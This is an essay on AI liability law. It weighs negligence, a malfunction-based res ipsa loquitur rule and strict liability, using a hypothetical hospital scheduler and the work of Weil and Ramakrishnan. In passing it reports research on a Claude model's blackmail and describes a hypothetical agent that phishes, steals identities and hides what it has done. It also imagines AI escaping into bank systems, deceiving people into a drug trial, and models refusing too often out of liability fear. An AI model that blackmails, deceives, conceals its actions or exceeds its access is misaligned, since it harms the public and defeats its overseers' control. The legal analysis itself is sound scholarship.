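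The scheduler's opacity matters less than it may seem. Without knowing how it ranks patients, an expert can run the delivered version on another hospital's old records and see whether it puts sick walk-in patients last. Herbosch criticises the common assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and defeats ordinary ideas of causation, noting that human decisions are imperfect too. Courts already decide whether better brakes would have prevented a crash without being able to look inside the driver's brain.

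The comparison is much harder if the missing precaution is a different way of training a large model, because someone would have to retrain at least part of the model, and usually only the developer can. *Catastrophic Liability* says that the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible for outsiders to assess whether the safety measures a company reports reduce the main risks. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), recent European reforms explicitly acknowledge that injured people are at a disadvantage in proving such claims.

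Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude's blackmail illustrates this difficulty. Suppose a real victim had complained that Anthropic skipped the obvious precaution of training on examples of good behaviour. That training cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, so it would have had about a 32% chance of preventing the harm. The version with ethical reasoning cut misbehaviour to about 3%, which would make the chance 86%. But a developer could hardly have been careless for skipping that version before anyone knew it worked better.

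In *Zuchowicz*, the appeal court accepted an inference of causation from the kind of accident. That inference helps a claimant only if they can point to a careless act, something the developer should have done differently.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil thinks many people harmed by advanced AI will be in this position. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a long law review article, states that a claimant must identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, and that not building or deploying the system doesn't count.

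Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, illustrates the limit with an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It generally won't ask whether the trip was worth the danger to other people, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

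In another of Weil's examples, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done, so even a careful user would not notice or prevent it. The victims may be unable to name any precaution that would have stopped the developer's model from doing this. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil concludes that negligence "has no purchase" when harm comes from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent.

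Weil proposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for the same rule by comparing AI to dynamite. Tunnels and mines need blasting, but debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful everyone is, so whoever does the blasting pays for the damage. Under this rule, a developer would have a reason to look for better precautions than the established ones, because it would pay whenever those failed.

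### Can releasing the system be careless in itself?

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has misdescribed negligence. A jury can find that a company was careless to release a model despite a large remaining risk, even if no technique would have made the model safer. Economists often say that negligence controls only how carefully people do something, not how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan replies that a risky release can be described as a matter of either care or amount, and that courts have held people negligent for going ahead with something they could not make safe enough.

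Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. But the woman lost because balls had left the ground so rarely that the risk was very small.

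Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes keep such questions from the jury, partly out of deference to social norms. For example, nobody expects a court to ask whether a truck driver should have taken a shorter but uglier route that would have endangered fewer pedestrians. Ramakrishnan thinks no similar norm permits companies to release AI systems that may do serious harm in ways nobody can predict. That seems right for a model that might steal from strangers, but it may become less true as people come to see such systems as ordinary.

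The two scholars disagree partly about what judges will do, and no court has yet decided an AI case on this point. Ramakrishnan's reply is convincing where the remaining risk is large, but it does little for families like that of the one patient among 500 hospitals. If the scheduler's benefits to patients exceeded $20,000 per hospital, releasing it after a proper trial was reasonable, and a jury that followed the law would reject their claim. Ramakrishnan can accept that result, because negligence law is meant to excuse reasonable risks. Weil would make the developer pay whenever the activity counts as abnormally dangerous, even if the release was a good decision.

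### When the behaviour itself is evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan does think that negligence law requires too much proof from some claimants. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family can probably find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the search is expensive and uncertain, which reduces their likely settlement and may stop them from suing. So Ramakrishnan would let a claimant who proves that a model clearly malfunctioned go to the jury without further proof of breach.

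The idea comes from a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He did not have to show who had dropped it, because barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless.

Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction. Under one, a model malfunctions if it does something seriously harmful that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Under the other, it malfunctions if it violates a clear expectation of safety. The weaker version of the rule allows a jury to find carelessness but doesn't require it to. The stronger version requires the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

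The scheduler would not meet the first definition, because no crime resembles putting patients in the wrong order. It might meet the second, since people expect such a tool to notice readings that call for immediate treatment. Ramakrishnan draws a similar line for medical chatbots, between inventing plainly false information and suggesting a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. If the man's readings had been ambiguous, his family would need other evidence.

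Geistfeld (2026) explains in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that consumers adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers don't expect it to be free of risk, so an injury that an AI system causes isn't necessarily a malfunction. Geistfeld is writing about product liability, but the point applies here too. If the rule covered every bad outcome, it would expose developers to liability for reasonable risks.

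The malfunction rule also doesn't settle the case, because the family must still prove causation and the developer can show the jury a well-designed trial that the scheduler passed. Claimants may keep looking for evidence of carelessness even though the rule no longer requires it. The early suits against OpenAI include detailed allegations of rushed testing, probably because proof of bad conduct can increase damages. These suits suggest an answer to the objection, which Ramakrishnan considers, that claimants will stop looking for such evidence and the public will learn less about how companies work.

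### Judging the failure by its cause or by its frequency

Other proposals avoid asking whether the developer could have foreseen the error. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that tort law handles AI poorly because its categories assume foreseeable errors, while AI makes unusual ones. It proposes basing liability on why the system failed. Developers would have to track the provenance of their workflows. For the scheduler, that would include where its training records came from and who changed the system afterwards.

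This suits the hospital case well. The records would show that nearly all the urgent patients in the training data came by ambulance, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible. If they showed instead that the hospital had retrained the scheduler on its own badly labelled data, that would be a reason to hold the hospital responsible.

A rule that depends on why a model misbehaved would be harder to apply when nobody can find the reason. Anthropic disclosed its model's blackmail in 2025 but didn't publish an explanation until the following year, although it had the model, the training data and a research team. There are still two competing explanations for InstructGPT's answer about stealing from a grocery store. A court would need a rule for such cases, and the sensible one would be to hold missing records against the company that should have kept them.

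As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains, Mihailis Diamantis would judge an AI system only by its results, and would call it reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average for everyone who does that task, human or machine. Suppose hospital staff rank 80% of emergency patients and cause 4 avoidable deaths per 100,000, while existing software ranks the rest and causes 2. The weighted average is 3.6, so a scheduler that causes 3 would be reasonable, however strange its mistakes are.

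A court could apply this test without understanding the network, but it would have to define the task. The same scheduler might cause 12 deaths per 100,000 walk-in patients, three times the rate when staff rank them. It would then be reasonable at ranking emergency patients but unreasonable at ranking walk-in patients, so the family and the developer would again argue about how generally to describe the problem.

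### Foreseeability and later acts under strict liability

Even under strict liability, foreseeability matters when a court decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The *Restatement (Third)* requires a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. The activity must also not be in common usage, and Ramakrishnan expects this requirement to become a bigger obstacle as more companies build highly capable models. Courts have also mostly refused to apply this liability to those who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. A scheduler with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a death would probably not qualify.

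Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to impose strict liability because the danger of upsetting nervous animals isn't what makes blasting abnormally dangerous.

Under Section 522 of the *Restatement (Second)*, the defendant stays strictly liable even if the harm was caused by the unexpected innocent, careless or reckless conduct of a third person, the action of an animal, or a force of nature. This is harsher than the negligence rules, under which an extraordinary event can end liability. The section does not mention deliberate acts. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives store in Alaska to hide their theft. The companies responsible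 for the store were still liable, because an explosion was the kind of harm that made the store dangerous and the thieves' act was not extraordinary enough to excuse the companies.

The *Restatement (Third)* has no special rule for unexpected acts. Its risk standard covers strict liability as well as negligence, so whether a later act was careless or criminal, a court asks if the harm resulted from the risks that made the activity abnormally dangerous. Suppose a state imposed strict liability on frontier models because they may break into computers, and a customer's technician accidentally connected one to a bank's systems. Under section 522, the developer would be liable even if nobody could have expected the technician's mistake. Under the newer rule, it would be liable if escapes through human error were among the risks that justified strict liability, which they probably were. The two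 rules would lead to different results only for very strange events.

The model's own choice would be an even weaker defence here than in negligence, since a model that acts unexpectedly is the danger that justifies strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a bill that expressly rules out this defence. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. Narrow tools like the scheduler would be exempt. A company that lets anyone download its model, however, would be strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, and only for five years after release.

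Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also accepts that proximate cause would limit strict liability. Meta could plausibly be liable if it gave away a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a bioweapon. But it would not be liable if Chinese companies learned from the model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone.

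Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would make a developer liable if a claimant proved that the system's conduct would be a tort if done by a person, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. This use of foreseeability is unusual because the claim against the developer would be stronger when the conduct was harder for others to foresee. The scheduler's developer might escape liability under the bill by warning the hospital about walk-in patients, since the hospital could then have foreseen the problem if it counted as the user.

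### What each rule costs

| Rule | Cost to injured people | Cost to developers | Cost to useful releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | They must find a precaution and prove it would have worked, and get nothing for reasonable risks | Lawsuits over what was reasonable | Smallest, though fear of mistaken verdicts may still hold some back |
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | They reach a jury more cheaply but may still lose there | More trials and more pressure to settle | Greater where good and bad behaviour are hard to tell apart |
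| Strict liability | They must still prove causation and find a developer able to pay | Paying for harm that no reasonable care would have prevented | Greatest where most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it |

Under strict liability, the scheduler's developer would expect to pay $20,000 per hospital for the remaining risk. If it earns $15,000 from each sale, it has to raise the price or stop selling the scheduler. A hospital that knows the scheduler saves lives should be willing to pay the extra $5,000, so the product would probably stay on the market. Ramakrishnan worries more about general-purpose models, which benefit many people who pay little or nothing for them. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used a truthful answer about safe doses of a medicine to harm themselves, it would train its model to refuse such questions far too often.

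Weil would solve this by subsidising AI work that benefits the public instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't make any particular answer less risky to give, and that nobody could administer a subsidy for each kind of answer. This reply is strong for chatbots but weaker for an agent that steals identities, because society loses very little when developers try harder to prevent identity theft.

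Strict liability and negligence also differ when the harm would exceed the developer's assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, in which case it would survive.

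Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, each suffers $100,000 of harm, and a jury finds that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each person would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation. Courts or legislatures would have to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, and the jury would need an estimate of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so an insurer would have to assess the risk before release.

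Some scholars would choose a different rule for each kind of harm. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the setting, and would consider what insurance is available. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue) proposes a federal scheme like workers' compensation for certain kinds of AI, with fixed payments and no lawsuits in state courts. If such a scheme covered hospital schedulers, the man's family would be paid without proving that anyone was careless, but they could not have a jury decide whether anyone had been careless.
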